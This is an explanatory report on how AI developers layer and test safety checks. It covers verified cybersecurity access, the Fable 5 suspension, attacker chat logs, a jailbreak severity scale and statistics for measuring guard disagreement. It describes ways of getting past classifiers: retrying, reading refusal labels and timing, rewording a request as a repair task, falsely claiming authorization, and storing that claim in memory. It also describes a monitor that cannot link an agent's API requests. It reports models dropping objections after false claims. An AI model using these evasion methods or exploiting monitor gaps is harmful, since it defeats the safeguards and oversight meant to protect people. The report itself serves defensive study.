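Changing the order of the checks doesn't show whether a user has permission to test a system, so developers verify some customers separately and apply different checks to those customers' requests.

OpenAI does this for security professionals through Trusted Access for Cyber, also known as Daybreak access. The program is meant for defensive work on systems that the user owns, operates or is explicitly authorized to test. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity and intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

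A simple calculation shows why this evidence is so useful. Suppose that attackers ask for a working exploit ten times as often as honest users do, and that the developer blocks any request with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. The numbers here are invented:

| Type of account | Share belonging to attackers | Odds that an exploit request is harmful | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
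| Ordinary | 1 in 50 | 10 × 1/49 ≈ 0.20 | 17% | Block |
| Verified | 1 in 5,000 | 10 × 1/4,999 ≈ 0.002 | 0.2% | Pass |

Both verdicts are reasonable even if the two requests are identical word for word. The difference comes entirely from the accounts, so a better text classifier would not remove it.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes two levels of access. One, Daybreak Blue, is the recommended starting point for most defenders and provides general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to authorized defensive work. A user's identity can also give them access to a different model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, an announcement from November, introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within limits set by the researcher, and directs interested users to Daybreak.

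Verified access through Daybreak Blue affected more than proof-of-concept exploits. It also raised GPT-6 Astra's completion of red-teaming tasks, which are authorized trial attacks, from 7.4% to 76.9%. With this access, Astra completed all the tasks that involved finding, analyzing and patching vulnerabilities, but it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of cybersecurity requests that went beyond the program's intended scope.

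An important weakness of verification is that it establishes facts about a person or organization, not about each request. An approved tester could attack a system outside the agreed scope, or a thief could take over the account. OpenAI includes both possibilities in its threat model. It continues to monitor verified users, and it gives individual members only standard access unless they turn on stronger account security.

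OpenAI can be even less sure who is sending a request when a business builds its own product on the API, because one account may carry requests from thousands of people. These businesses can attach a safety identifier to their traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person who misuses the product without cutting off the whole business.

### One model in several products

The same model can also have different checks in different products. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. By design, Mythos 5 might therefore fully answer a request that Fable 5's classifiers block.

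Other differences come from how the products work. An approved Daybreak user can turn on reduced refusals with a switch in the Codex app. Programmers using OpenAI's Responses API must instead send requests from an approved organization and project with the right settings. If they omit the cybersecurity access setting for GPT-6.1 Terra, the standard safeguards apply. The same verified person could therefore get help in one product and a refusal in the other.

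OpenAI's monitor for agents that act outside their user's instructions varies even more. It reads the agent's written reasoning and actions, and it can pause or end a conversation if it finds a serious problem. What it can do with GPT-6 Astra depends on the product:

| Product or interface | Does the monitor run? | Can it pause the conversation automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | Yes |
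| Responses API, with stored reasoning or a continuous connection | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with neither | Yes, but it can't link requests into a full history | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

OpenAI leaves out the older Chat Completions API because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there, which should limit what an agent can do. The interface in the third row is more worrying. An agent can take many steps through it, but each request arrives without an identifier linking it to the others, so the monitor can't assemble the sequence that might reveal a problem. If the customer has set up alerts, the monitor can still send one about a single suspicious request, but the customer then has to stop the agent.

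## How attackers find and use the gaps

An attacker usually can't see which checks a system runs or what each one reads. To get harmful help, the attacker has to learn which check blocked a request, find a form of the request that this check passes, and still get a useful answer from the model. The last step can be difficult because a disguise that hides a request's purpose from a classifier may also confuse the model.

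Attackers can need far fewer attempts if the system reveals which check blocked each one. As an invented example, suppose two checks each pass 1 in 100 versions of a harmful request, and changes that satisfy one check don't affect the other. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about 100 × 100 = 10,000 attempts on average to get past both. An attacker who also learns which check blocked it can work on the checks separately, which takes about 100 + 100 = 200 attempts. Real checks are rarely this independent, but researchers have defeated a layered system by getting past its stages one at a time.

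### What a refusal gives away

When a classifier blocks a request sent through Anthropic's API, the response usually names the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology, and adds a short explanation. Anthropic's guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that programmers need this label because the best model for a retry depends on the policy area, and in one area they should change the prompt instead. But the label can also help an attacker work out which classifier to get past.

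Attackers can also learn from timing. A block before any text appears suggests that the prompt triggered it, while a block partway through suggests that something in the reply did. If the system switches to a fallback model before sending any text, the wait for the first word includes the time spent on the blocked attempt. Anthropic announces these switches anyway, so the delay tells an attacker little more. A developer that hid its switches, as Anthropic originally planned to do for some requests, would also have to disguise the delay.

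Retries matter even when a refusal reveals nothing else. If each attempt has a probability p of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a check, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 63% chance in 100. A check that blocks 99% of attempts is therefore much weaker against someone who can keep trying.

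Anthropic has made some retries more expensive. When Fable 5 launched, the company did not charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before any output (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). It now charges for such blocks in three categories: biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

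It chose these categories because their classifiers produce few false alarms. Blocked cybersecurity requests are still free, although they count against the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much the customer can send in a given time. Charging for them would make many honest programmers pay for the classifier's mistakes. A wide safety margin therefore also weakens security, because it limits how harshly a developer can penalize failed attempts.

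Skilled testers can achieve a lot with very little information. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a method developed by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026 that uses only a system's responses. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it.

### The Fable 5 suspension

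The gap that led to Fable 5's suspension was much simpler. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards over the previous month. Amazon's researchers tested it that week and found a way around those safeguards.

Kahn (2026) describes the technique in *'Fix this code'*, based on an account by Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's report. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security problems but wrote patches when they asked it to repair the code. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches.

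A request to fix the security flaws in a piece of code is very close to the running example, "find the security flaws in this code". A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and a patch can show an attacker where the flaw was. But Anthropic's rules class repairing known flaws as benign and finding flaws as dual use, so a classifier that follows their wording can block the request to find flaws and allow the request to fix them.

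Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but the report also reached the government. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

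On June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get approval before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had described a "national security threat" without giving details.

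Anthropic then confirmed that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match Fable 5's results. It still trained the new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false refusals. Anthropic expects any information that still gets through to be too vague to help an attacker.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

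### A minor breach or a warning?

Anthropic considers the episode a minor jailbreak that reached into the safety margin but not the dangerous abilities behind it. Moussouris went further and argued that defenders need an AI model most for writing and testing patches. She predicted that any attempt to fix the gap would only make the model worse for defense. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the export controls. They argued that several other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way.

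Officials maintained that the technique unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. During the suspension, CNAS wrote that the severity of the problem was still contested. It also cited a separate result in Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, in which the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

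The evidence supports Anthropic's view of how much harm Amazon's technique could do. If much weaker models can produce the same output, blocking it in Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker. Anthropic based the comparison on its own tests, but the letter's signatories made a similar point from their experience with other models.

The episode is more worrying as evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic had given Fable 5 its widest safety margin yet, and testers got past it within days by asking for a closely related task. The UK institute's jailbreak is more concerning because it doesn't depend on the disputed Amazon report, though its seriousness depends on what it got the model to do. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

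Moussouris was partly right about the repair. The classifier stopped the reported technique, but it also hindered programmers doing ordinary work. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed much of what it had blocked in June.

### What attackers' own logs show

Professional testers are paid to find gaps, so their methods may differ from those of ordinary criminals. In August 2026 Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs that some attackers had accidentally left exposed online. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex store these logs on the user's computer. The attackers ranged from novices to experts and mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

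Talos found that the attackers usually just claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the system they wanted to attack, and the model complied. Others described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a program that pays people for reporting flaws. One fraudster stored the claim of permission in the tool's long-term memory, so it applied to every later session. Talos found no elaborate encodings or tricks.

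In one case, the operator of a bulk email system asked a model whether a planned mailing was legal, and the model warned that the mailing resembled phishing. The operator then claimed that the recipients were former users of the same service. The model dropped its objection and suggested an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted the claim.

Other refusals came too late. One person with little programming knowledge had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model began to resist as signs of a real attack accumulated, but by then it had delivered the basic tool. The user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic.

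The models were also inconsistent about authorization. Talos examined 64 sessions from an operator who tested websites for flaws, possibly as a legitimate consultant. The model refused to run an exploit against one live website without written authorization. In other conversations, it helped with attacks on passwords and defenses after the operator made a brief claim to own the site.

These methods depend on disagreement between checks to very different degrees:

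| What happened | Why it worked | Role of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker claimed permission | The model accepted a claim it couldn't verify | None, if every other check also accepted the claim |
| The attacker split a project across sessions and files | Each part looked harmless | Some, if a check on the whole project would have blocked it |
| The model refused after building the tool | The evidence of harm came too late | An early verdict conflicted with a later one |
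| The model applied different limits in different conversations | Its judgement was inconsistent | The same check disagreed with itself |
| The attacker switched to an uncensored model | The new model didn't refuse | None, because the attacker had left the guarded system |

The most common method therefore seems to cause several checks to miss the same attack, rather than exploit a conflict between them. Adding another classifier that reads the same false claim may not help much, but verifying the user's identity and authorization should help more, since the checks lack the information needed to tell whether the claim is true.

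The logs don't show how common each kind of failure is. They contain prompts and replies but not the results of a provider's hidden classifiers, so a check may have flagged a conversation without stopping it. Talos also doesn't report how many logs it examined or how often attackers succeeded. Its sample covers only attackers who carelessly exposed their records, and more careful ones may use better methods. Even skilled attackers have little reason to develop a complicated jailbreak while a simple lie works, so their methods could change as models become harder to deceive.

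Safeguards sometimes slowed attackers down. Models frequently asked less convincing bug hunters for proof of authorization, but sometimes continued after being told again that the work was for a bounty. In one case, a model refused to look for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram. The attacker argued with it for a long time, then switched to an uncensored model. The attacker's AI agent later copied a database of more than 1,300 users from one app.

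### A scale for rating jailbreaks

During the Fable 5 dispute, companies and the government had no common way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level help that could have severe consequences |
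| Breadth | How many kinds of attack or target it works on | One technique that works for many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Success within one or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Instructions that are already public |

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

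If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, so a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell would get the lowest rating today. At the other extreme, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a hypothetical public prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks.

Amazon's technique would also have a capability gain of zero according to Anthropic's own tests, so its calculated level would be CJS-0. Its simplicity wouldn't count, because the scoring would stop before reaching the other axes. The government held that the technique did unlock dangerous capabilities, so the scale would have identified exactly where the two sides disagreed, but they would also have needed tests that both trusted to resolve the disagreement.

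CNAS proposes that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on models from across the industry. It suggests rating jailbreaks on slightly different axes from those in Anthropic's draft, which has no separate axis for whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also during long agent tasks. By September OpenAI was also working with other companies on a common rating system.

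### After someone has used a gap

The developer can still act against an account after an attack gets through. Searching for a gap usually produces many blocked requests, which are evidence of an attack even if the final request looks harmless. In the earlier example, each attempt had a 1% chance of success. If the developer banned each account after ten blocked attempts, the attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding with each account and would need 10 or 11 accounts on average.

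Such a strict rule would be hard to combine with a wide safety margin, because an honest security professional could also trigger ten blocks in a day. Developers therefore need to consider what the blocked requests have in common, not just count them. They can also use a milder measure than a ban, as OpenAI does when it applies stricter refusals to higher-risk accounts.

Bans work only if the attacker can't easily return. When OpenAI disables an account, it may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. This makes repeated attacks harder, but it does little to stop an attacker who already has what they wanted or who switches to an uncensored model.

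Bug bounties can alert developers to a gap before criminals use it. Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne for reporting possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to begin temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Sorting the reports can be a large job. 0DIN, which runs a bounty program for AI vulnerabilities, receives hundreds of submissions a month and ranks them with its own scoring system.

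The developer can then retrain the model or its classifiers using what it has learned. OpenAI credits new training techniques for GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cybersecurity jailbreaks. OpenAI also retests the jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds, in case a later change has reopened an old gap. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was ready within three weeks of Amazon's report, but its 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon described, so a different way of asking for the same help would need its own test.

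## How developers find inconsistent verdicts

An attacker has to guess which check stopped a request, but the developer can record what every check decided. Ordinary logs don't show whether the later checks would have agreed with the input classifier when it blocks a request, because the live system never runs them on that request.

### Running every check on the same requests

Developers can get the missing verdicts from a shadow run, in which they run each check on the same sample of real traffic and record the results without acting on them, so no verdict ends the process early. If the input classifier flags "find the security flaws in this code", an isolated copy of the main model still writes a reply, and the exchange classifier still judges it. In a cascade, the second stage also has to judge requests that the first stage would have passed.

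The log should include each check's verdict, score, threshold, version and policy. With the scores, the developer can try other thresholds later without repeating the run. The developer then compares the checks two at a time, making 21 comparisons for a system with seven checks.

Anthropic ran its newest cascade in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The activation probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Public data is a poor substitute for such a run. Two of Anthropic's earlier systems refused the same share of WildChat conversations, but one refused about twice as much live traffic as the other.

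The December figures measure refusals and cost. To learn what the probe misses, a developer would also have to run the second stage on some of the 94.5% of traffic that the probe didn't escalate.

### Why 98% agreement can be poor

Here is an invented shadow run in which checks A and B each judge 10,000 requests:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 60 | 140 | 200 |
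| **A passes** | 40 | 9,760 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The checks agree on 9,820 requests, or 98.2%. But most requests are harmless, and two checks that flagged requests at random would agree almost as often. If A flagged a random 2% and B a random 1%, their expected agreement would be:

0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9704

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

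κ = (0.982 − 0.9704) / (1 − 0.9704) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa is low here because both checks flagged only 60 of the 240 requests that at least one of them flagged. Part of the disagreement comes from A's lower threshold or broader policy. Even if A flagged everything that B flags, kappa would be only 0.66, because A flags twice as many requests as B.

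Guard models with similar flag rates can still disagree about which answers to flag. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used three guard models to judge answers that other models had written with the help of retrieved documents. Llama Guard flagged 14% of the answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, while the other two pairs had 0.47 and 0.48. These figures imply that each pair disagreed on roughly 10% to 16% of the answers. Each guard was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others.

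Kappa can also make a tiny disagreement look serious. In *DeflectBench* (2026), a test of whether models produce misleading arguments, two sets of ratings differed on one question for only 0.2% of a Claude model's replies. Kappa was still 0.57, because only 0.3% of the replies had the feature being rated.

Kappa also depends on the sample. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares seven filters and guards on 308,308 sentences, calculating kappa once for the whole set and once for the flagged sentences alone. In the invented example, kappa is 0.39 for all the requests but −0.35 for the 240 flagged ones, because the smaller set leaves out every request that both checks passed. A developer should therefore keep the four counts as well as kappa.

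### Having people judge the conflicts

The table shows where the checks disagree but not which one is right, so people have to read the flagged requests. They should do this without knowing which check raised the flag. Suppose they reach these conclusions:

| Flagged by | Requests | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Only A | 140 | 40 | 100 |
| Only B | 40 | 10 | 30 |

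B was right in 110 of the 180 conflicts and A in 70. But A caught 40 harmful requests that B missed, while B caught 10 that A missed. A developer who kept whichever check was right more often would choose B and let through 30 more harmful requests than with A.

McNemar's test, which Young used to compare guard models, shows whether such a difference could be luck. It uses only the cases where one check succeeds and the other fails. For the harmful requests, the result is (40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

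Human reviewers also disagree. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of safety judgements about images and text, two people chose whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels. The researchers sent the 4,032 disagreements for a further decision, along with 932 cases in which both people agreed but a model gave a different answer. Rechecking those 932 cases can reveal mistakes that both people made.

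Sometimes a check conflicts with a benchmark's label. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviews 1,420 apparent errors by its guard and concludes that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them and the guard in 45.6%, with the rest unresolved. The benchmark was wrong in 77% of the guard's apparent misses but only 3% of its apparent false alarms. Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

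That improvement is probably overstated. The developers reviewed only the cases where the guard and the benchmark disagreed, and they judged those by their own policy. Any prompt that both had mislabeled still counted as correct, so the review could lower the guard's error rate but never raise it.

### Estimating what both checks missed

The same problem affects the 9,760 requests that neither A nor B flagged, because nobody has reviewed them. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of how many of these requests are harmful. A biologist marks some animals, releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch is marked.

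In the example, A caught 90 harmful requests, B caught 60, and 50 of these were the same. A therefore caught 50 of B's 60, or 83%. If A also catches 83% of all harmful requests, then its 90 catches imply this total:

90 × 60 / 50 = 108

The reviewers found 100 harmful requests, so both checks apparently missed about 8.

The estimate depends on the two checks missing requests independently. If they tend to miss the same requests, A catches a larger share of the requests B catches than of all harmful requests, so 83% is too high for A's recall. Suppose the traffic also contained 40 harmful requests in a language that neither check can process. Both would miss all 40, so the estimated total would still be 108, but the true total would be 148 and A's real recall would be 61%.

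To detect a blind spot like this, the developer needs people to read a random sample of requests from the "neither" cell. If the cell contains 48 harmful requests, a sample of 1,000 should include about five. If it contains only 8, the sample has about a 42% chance of including none. Even if reviewers find none, the cell could still contain nearly 30 harmful requests, at the usual 95% confidence level. Reviewers can find more harmful requests by also sampling where misses are likely, such as among requests just below a threshold or from accounts that the developer later banned.

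Even a large sample of traffic contains only what users sent while it was being collected. If no attacker has discovered a gap yet, ordinary traffic won't reveal it, so testers also have to attack the system themselves and write new harmful requests.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy on Young's 145 new prompts was the largest in that 2025 study, but the other guards also did worse than on the public prompts. These are the results for six of the ten:

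| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

The guards did worst on 28 new prompts that presented harmful requests as corporate work. Across all the guards, about 97% of the verdicts on these prompts were wrong.

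Some of the drops are partly due to the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that passes almost everything will score better on the public set. Based on Young's totals, Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it was about equally weak on both. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones, so the mix doesn't fully explain its drop.

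The new set is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and Young may have chosen styles of attack that seemed likely to work. The results are still a good reason to keep some test prompts private. A small drop alone isn't enough to recommend a guard, because Granite Guardian 3.2 was only slightly better than chance on the public prompts.

### Tests that need no labels

Developers can find some errors without human review, which is slow. They reword a request, translate it or change its format while keeping the meaning, then count how often a check's verdict changes. If "find the security flaws in this code" passes and a faithful French translation doesn't, at least one verdict is wrong.

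Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) contrasts it with differential testing, which gives the same input to several systems, as a shadow run does. *LLMORPH* (2026), a tool for testing language models this way, can use far more data than ordinary tests because nobody has to label the inputs. For translations, *MrGuard* (2025) defines a consistency score as the share of prompts that get the same verdict in both languages.

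Researchers used this approach on moderation software before guard models were common. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, studied 2,000 real messages to learn how people disguise abuse, spam and pornography. They derived eleven ways to alter characters, words or sentences from these messages, and applied them to toxic messages in English and Chinese. The altered messages evaded Google's software up to 83.9% of the time, Huawei's up to 82.5% and Baidu's up to 51%. Retraining a research model on altered messages cut its failure rate to between 0% and 5.9% without reducing its accuracy on the original test. That result doesn't show how the model would handle other kinds of disguise.

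Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did the same for sound in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, for example by changing the pitch or adding noise. The highest failure rate for each of five commercial products ranged from 16.7% to 51.1%. Both studies chose changes that were likely to evade detection, so we can't infer much from their rates about ordinary variation in how people write or speak.

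Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested ordinary variation on six guard models. They had a language model reword replies, then measured how often at least one rewording changed the guard's verdict. They grouped the results by how safe the guard had rated the original reply:

| Guard model | Rated clearly unsafe | Uncertain | Rated clearly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
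| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The first column is the most worrying, because it suggests that rewording often turned a confident "unsafe" into "safe". But round figures such as 50% and 75% may mean that some groups had few replies. The rewordings also didn't always keep the meaning. The researchers used a small language model to filter out bad ones. On a standard test of sentence similarity, people had rated only 64% of the pairs it accepted as very similar. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but also rejected nearly all the good pairs.

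Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give every rewording of a reply the same score. (Pham and colleagues' UniGuard used a similar idea to match versions of a case in different formats.) When the shared score was a plain average, the guards became very consistent but slightly less accurate, because their scores drifted toward "safe". A guard that labels everything safe is perfectly consistent, so consistency alone can't show that a guard works.

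A more cautious target avoided this by using a lower safety score when a few rewordings looked much safer than the rest. It reduced the average rate of changed verdicts for all six guards. The rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard and from 35.0% to 6.5% for the smaller ShieldGemma. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The benefit carried over only partly to styles that weren't in the training data, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Three of the six guards became less consistent in these styles on replies they had first rated clearly safe.

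Demirkiran and Ernstberger included a spacing control in their translation study because some verdicts change for no meaningful reason. The control alone changed 12.7% of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts. ShieldAgent, a guard built for AI agents, changed 1.6% of its verdicts in the spacing control and 12.1% when the request was in Swahili. Many of the Swahili changes were improvements, since the rate at which it blocked harmless steps was 5.3 percentage points lower than in English.

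Rewording the requests in English had much less effect than translating them. For every general-purpose guard, the share of verdicts that changed was at most 1.4 points higher than with the spacing control. Pinneri and Louizos probably found larger effects because they reworded the text being judged and counted a failure if any of several versions changed the verdict. Demirkiran and Ernstberger left the agent's actions unchanged, and these actions often contain enough evidence for a verdict.

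An average can also hide a serious failure. A guard called TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps for one request about Paris hotels, but 92% after the request was translated into Turkish. The developer should therefore look at the requests with the most changed verdicts as well as the overall rate.

Finding the cause is harder. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests of this kind on three language models. It notes that a failure doesn't point to a faulty line of code the way it often does in ordinary software. The cause may lie in the model's training.

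### Checking verdicts on text that nobody may read

Some customers don't allow anyone to read their traffic, so people can't judge which of the conflicting verdicts is right. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether another model could predict when a guard is wrong. The method needs only the text and the guard's verdict, so it can be used on closed products.

The researchers, who work at Microsoft, ran three guards on 13 labeled public datasets and recorded which verdicts were correct. They used 12 of the datasets to prepare a model that predicts whether a verdict is correct, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. The guards were open models that stood in for closed ones. The most successful approach gave GPT-5.4 ten labeled examples. The table compares its best version for each guard with simply trusting the guard:

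| Guard model | Guard's accuracy | Accuracy of GPT-5.4's predictions | Gain in points | Datasets with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 25.8 | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 11.2 | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% | 13.6 | 9 of 13 |

A guard can give only two verdicts, so predicting that one is wrong amounts to giving the other. CorrectGuard is therefore a second check that receives the first one's verdict. Some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being more capable than the guards, which would also explain why CorrectGuard helped the weakest guard most. With Qwen3Guard, it helped on fewer than half of the datasets.

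It helped least when privacy rules kept even machines from reading the text. For this case, the researchers replaced each text with a noisy string of bits meant to hide its content. Compared with trusting the guard, results improved by 0.9 points for Granite Guardian and 3.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard, but fell by 0.5 for Qwen3Guard.

Faulkner and colleagues also used smaller models to estimate the probability that each verdict is correct. These models were better at ranking verdicts by likely correctness than at estimating a guard's overall accuracy. Even the best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 points on average. But an operator who could tolerate errors in 15% of accepted verdicts could use the best rankings to accept between 37.5% and 52% of all verdicts and send the rest to a stronger check.

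### Retesting after each change

A change to a model, threshold or policy can create new conflicts, so developers have to repeat these tests. Running the old and new versions on the same requests shows which verdicts changed, even when the totals match. For example, a new version of check A may still flag 200 requests but have gained 30 correct flags and lost 30 others. The developer can also keep past conflicts and successful attacks as a permanent test set, as OpenAI does with old jailbreaks.

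Anthropic resets its classifiers' thresholds when it builds a new system. In its January 2026 research, it generally kept the refusal rate on WildChat the same and had testers attack each new system in much the same way. Without a common refusal rate, a new classifier might look more robust because it refuses more. HaloGuard's developers set a separate threshold for each category of harm, so they can tolerate more false alarms in categories where missing harmful content would be worse.

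They also rerun a test in 17 languages at every major stage of training and compare the results with those in English. This can reveal problems that an English test would miss. The smaller HaloGuard model flags 4.3% of harmless prompts in English but 68.5% in a group of Indian languages and 62.7% in a group of Southeast Asian ones.

Developers should also retest a guard when they change its instructions, even if the model stays the same. Young tried seven instruction formats on five guards. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

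When the policy changes, some of the old labels become wrong. After the rule change in Fable 5.1, the new classifier correctly allows "find the security flaws in this code", but that verdict would count as a miss in a test set that still labels the request as one to block. Reviewers therefore have to relabel the affected requests before anyone uses them to compare the two versions.

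## Combining verdicts so that one check covers another's misses

Suppose a shadow run shows that the input classifier often flags "find the security flaws in this code" and the exchange classifier, which also reads the reply, usually passes it. The developer must then decide how the system should handle these requests. The system could block a request if either check flags it, block only if both do, merge the two scores into one, or send the conflict to another check. Each rule has a different effect on misses and false refusals, and all of them work less well when the checks make the same mistakes.

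### Four ways to combine verdicts

In this invented example, every check misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 2% of harmless ones, and the checks make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 2% |
| Block if either of two checks flags | 1% | 4.0% |
| Block only if both of two checks flag | 19% | 0.04% |
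| Block if any of three checks flags | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Block if at least two of three checks flag | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Run two checks and let a third settle conflicts | 2.8% | 0.12% |

Blocking whenever any check raises a flag gives the fewest misses, but every added check brings its own false alarms, which no other check can overrule. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for two of Meta's checks on AI agents, using a test in which attackers try to hijack an agent through hidden instructions. Together the checks cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%, but the share of tasks the agents completed also fell, from 47.7% to 42.7%. Used alone, one check lowered task completion by 0.7 percentage points and the other by 4.6, and the sum of these is close to the 5-point drop from using both.

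Requiring two flags has the opposite effect. It nearly eliminates false refusals, but an attacker only has to fool one of the two checks.

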